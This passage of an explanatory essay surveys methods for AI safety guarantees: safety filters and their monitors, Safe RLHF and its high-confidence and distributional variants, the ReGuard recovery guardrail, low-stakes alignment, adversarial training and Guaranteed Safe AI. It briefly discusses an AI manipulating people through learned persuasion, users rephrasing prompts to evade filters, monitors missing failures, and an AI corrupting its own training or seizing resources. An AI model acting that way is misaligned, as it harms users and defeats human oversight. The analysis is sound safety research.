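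The bound on behaviour is harder to choose. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers might exclude reckless behaviour, such as a person taking a harmful action while aware of the consequences. That seems fair for someone who microwaves a metal bowl after a warning. But it could also exclude people who are thinking of harming themselves, and the paper cites a chatbot that encouraged such thoughts as a reason for concern. If designers instead include every conceivable action, almost all recipes that involve a knife or a stove become unsafe, and the chatbot stops giving them, just as an overly cautious robot stops moving in a crowd.

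The theorem also depends on a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will work. Bajcsy and Fisac propose to learn one from the game, using the recursion

$$V(z)=\max_{a^{\text{AI}}}\ \min_{a^{\text{H}}}\ \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next state and $o$ the next observation of the world. The recursion takes the worst case over the user's actions but an *average* over observations. Suppose an assistant advises someone to put their savings into a single share. With 90 per cent probability the next observation is a higher price, in a state worth 1. With 10 per cent probability the price has collapsed and the person can no longer pay the rent, in a state worth $-5$. The average is 0.4, so the monitor permits the advice, although one outcome in ten is ruin.

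The definition of $V$ as a game contains no such average, so the two formulas agree only when the AI can predict each observation with certainty. Taking the minimum over possible observations would fix the recursion but make the filter more cautious. Chriat and Sun's filter has a similar weakness because it averages over disturbances.

Bajcsy and Fisac did not build such a filter in this paper. They expect learned components to allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare disasters would still be possible. They also warn that an AI that can plan around a person's reactions many steps ahead could use that ability to manipulate the person.

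### How language models learn to avoid harm

Companies commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When a single score covers both helpfulness and safety, a very helpful answer to a dangerous request can score higher than a safe refusal.

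Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. Their annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. From these judgments the researchers trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They first state the aim as a constraint on every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$:

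$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0\ \text{ for all } x,y.$$

Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they replaced it with

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+d\le 0,$$

where $d$ is a margin that the designers choose. This is the average-cost limit of a constrained Markov decision process, and the training adjusts a weight $\lambda$ on cost in the usual way.

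The cost model gives harmless answers negative scores, so they can offset harmful ones. If 99 answers score $-1$ and one scores $+90$, the average is $-0.09$, which meets the limit when $d$ is zero. The score also measures severity poorly. The cost model learns mainly from comparisons, and the probability that annotators find answer 1 more harmful than answer 2 is $\sigma(C_1-C_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 4.6 means they would do so 99 per cent of the time. A crude insult and fatal medical advice could each score 4.6 above a polite greeting, because annotators would almost always agree that each is more harmful than the greeting.

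After three rounds, the method had still cut the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, or about one in 41, and the answers had also become more helpful. Many of the prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. Dai and colleagues considered only single exchanges, so their method cannot account for a child who follows harmless-looking advice and later starts the microwave.

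### Stricter limits on the same score

The average in that constraint is itself an estimate from a limited number of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before release. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the prompts.
2. Train a model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, so that it is likely to pass the test.
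3. Generate answers to the prompts set aside, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Release the model if the bound meets the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

For $m$ test answers with mean cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound is

$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t$ depends on the required confidence. With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 10 and 90 per cent confidence, the second term is about 0.2. A model with an average cost of $-0.5$ would pass a limit of zero, and a model with an average of $-0.1$ would fail.

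HC-RLHF released no unsafe models in 30 trials when the permitted chance of releasing one was set at 10 per cent. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure are just enough to support the 10 per cent figure. In a single run at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. The published procedure compares the bound with zero even when the chosen limit is stricter, so an engineer who copied it would have to correct that step.

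This gives better evidence about the average, but the average can still hide an answer that scores $+90$. The guarantee also assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. Because those users are reacting to the model, the change in prompts is a policy-induced shift, which the method does not cover.

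Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, go further and constrain the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the new model should do at least as well as a reference model at every rank: its worst answer should cost no more than the reference model's worst answer, its second-worst no more than the second-worst, and so on. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of answers do not exceed, their method, RAD, requires

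$$\int_0^1\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero, so the formula adds up improvements and ignores deterioration. With $\kappa$ set to 10, as in the paper's experiments, a model that lowered the cost of 99 per cent of answers by 11 and raised the cost of the worst 1 per cent by 500 would score 10.89 and pass. The paper's proof of lower risk therefore requires that no rank gets worse. The researchers report that deterioration typically shrinks towards zero during training, but the constraint does not enforce this.

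RAD can give more weight to the worst answers. The version that weighted only the worst part of the distribution gave safe answers to 97 per cent of test prompts, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 55 per cent for the reference model. Two of RAD's seven versions did worse than Safe RLHF, at 92 and 88 per cent.

They then tested the models on HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training. Another language model rated the 97 per cent version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 28.6 per cent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 per cent, with ties on the rest. The best margin for any version was 30.4 to 20.7 per cent. The results varied by several points between training runs, so focusing on the worst answers seems to help only a little on these new prompts.

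All of these methods change the model during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the model fixed and balances reward against cost during text generation.

### When refusing is dangerous

Most guardrails for chatbots classify a request or an answer and block it if it looks harmful. This works for instructions to build a bomb, but not for an AI that is steering a car towards an obstacle, because the car will also crash if the AI gives no command. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a guardrail that substitutes a safer action (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025).

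They call it ReGuard. It is a small language model with about a billion parameters, which they trained by reinforcement learning on the consequences of its actions in a simulator. In the driving test, it works like this:

1. It receives a text description of the car's position and direction, the obstacles and the edges of the road.
2. For the action that another language model proposes, it estimates how close the car will come to failure if ReGuard does its best from then on.
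3. If the estimated margin is positive, it lets the action through.
4. Otherwise, it generates its own action.

The researchers first let ReGuard and several other systems steer for the whole journey.

| System steering the car | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
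| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on consequences clearly worked better here than training on a judge's opinion of each action. The general-purpose models were not trained for the task, and newer ones may do better.

ReGuard's monitor was much less reliable than its steering. It flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback failed, and passed the rest as safe. The filter theorem requires a monitor that predicts these failures, so the theorem gives no guarantee for ReGuard.

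When the guardrails only corrected other models, a conventional monitor that stopped the simulation at the first sign of danger had the lowest failure rate. Pandya and colleagues describe stopping this way as cheating, since a real car cannot leave the road by ending the program. The cars it guarded also reached their goals no more often than cars without it. Adding a separate recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was usually too late to recover.

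In an online shop, ReGuard had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while the model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five.

In the test most relevant to chatbots, ReGuard could only advise a driver, whom the researchers simulated with another language model. They told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so its task was to phrase the advice persuasively. When it gave advice only at dangerous moments, the share of successful journeys rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. In a version where ReGuard advised at every step, a driver who listened only to urgent advice succeeded on 53.3 per cent of journeys, compared with 42.9 per cent for the same model before training. Nearly half the journeys still failed because the driver did not follow the advice, even though it was correct. ReGuard learned to stress the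 danger and put the instruction in capital letters. This skill at overcoming reluctance could also be used for the manipulation that Bajcsy and Fisac warn about.

In this version, Pandya and colleagues no longer assume a worst-case user. They treat the user's reactions as part of how the world responds to the AI, and they define a state as safe if the AI has a policy that succeeds from there. Their simulated drivers have only two fixed personalities, so the tests do not show what happens when a driver reacts in some other way. The method also needs a simulator that reliably detects harm, which exists for shopping carts but not for loneliness or bad medical decisions.

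### Errors that retraining can correct

A limit on average harm can be good enough when the stakes are low. In the essay *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

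Under this assumption, distribution shift is no longer a serious danger. When conditions change, the system makes mistakes for a while, the developers retrain it on the new data, and the total damage in the meantime is small. Christiano puts a formula to this. Let $\rho$ be the most damage that a single decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions before new data affect the system, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose no more than about

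$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

in total, compared with a system that always acts as its developers intend. Suppose an assistant can lose at most $1 per decision and makes 100 decisions before retraining takes effect. Leaving out constant factors, it may lose $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents each. Over 100 million decisions, the figure falls to 1 cent each. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for simple, bowl-shaped training problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

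If the same assistant gains control of a company's accounts and can lose $1 million in one decision, the limit rises to $100,000 per decision over the first million decisions. Retraining no longer protects anybody, because it happens after the damage is done.

Whether the stakes are low also depends on whose losses count. A company can retrain its chatbot within weeks of discovering that it gave a dangerous cooking tip, but retraining does not help a child who has already followed the tip.

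In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the problem of aligning advanced AI into two parts. The first is judging whether an AI's action was good, which people find hard. This matters even when the stakes of each action are low, since a society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. The second is avoiding catastrophes, where a single failure is irreversible and there is no chance to learn from the first mistake.

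Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. They trained a filter to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, searched for injuries it missed, and added those examples to its training. After several rounds, people using a special search tool needed 26 minutes to find another miss, up from 13. The filter was harder to fool, but half an hour of searching would still usually be enough to find a miss.

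### Capability as a distribution shift

Making an AI more capable changes the situations it operates in. It can write programs that run, finish plans that earlier versions abandoned halfway, and persuade people those versions could not. Safety data from the weaker version contain few examples of these situations. As performance improves, users also give the AI more important tasks and check the results less. A developer can therefore cause a large distribution shift just by improving the AI, without any separate change in the outside world.

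The same shift affects the safety components. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified answers as safe or harmful with 95.6 per cent accuracy in the first round, but only 84.5 and 85.9 per cent in the next two. By then the chatbot had become safer and the researchers had started adding prompts from deliberate attacks, so the remaining harmful answers were probably harder to recognise. The figures do not separate the effects of these two changes on accuracy.

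In Christiano's formula, greater capability raises $\rho$ when it lets a single decision do more damage, and raises $k$ when it leads an AI to make more decisions between rounds of training. His assumption also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. An AI that became able to do either would turn a low-stakes situation into a high-stakes one, even if it had behaved perfectly until then. Its past behavior would be weak evidence of how it would use the new ability, because it lacked that ability at the time.

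Bajcsy and Fisac are more hopeful. They expect their assurances to become stronger as models improve, because a better model can recognise more hazards and predict people's reactions more accurately. This expectation is plausible for the child and the bowl, where the model's main failing is missing information. It is less reassuring if the model has learned to pursue something its developers did not intend, because the proposed filter relies on the model's own representation of the situation.

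### Guarantees for general AI

The most ambitious proposal would require a guarantee before deployment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A *world model* describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines what must not happen, and a *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The verifier's result can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

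A robot's safety filter is a small example. Its world model consists of equations for braking and a range of walking speeds, its specification forbids contact while the robot is moving, and the reachability calculation is the verifier. For a general AI, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and overestimate those effects where feasible. They do not ask for a complete model of the world, because how much detail is needed depends on the specification and on how people use the system.

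Critics doubt that anyone can build even the necessary part. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even with the rules, accurate enough data about the world would be hard to obtain. Dickson concludes that people should be "extremely skeptical" of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on identifying specific threats. A defence of the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls these two the most substantive written or recorded critiques its author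 knows of.

In a reply to Dickson's essay, one supporter argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The supporter also predicted that AI would match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and it has. Easier proofs remove a real obstacle to verification, but they do not make the world model more accurate. Settling for a probability instead of a proof does not solve this problem, because the probability comes from the same model.

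How much of the world the model must include depends on the specification. If an assistant must never spend more than $50, a payment system can enforce the limit, and the proof requires a model of the account but not of the customer. If the specification is instead that no customer may come to serious harm, the model must include what people do with their purchases and how they respond to advice. Dickson's objection has little force against the spending limit but a great deal against this broader promise. The spending limit alone would not prevent harm, since the assistant could still spend $20 on something that injures the customer.
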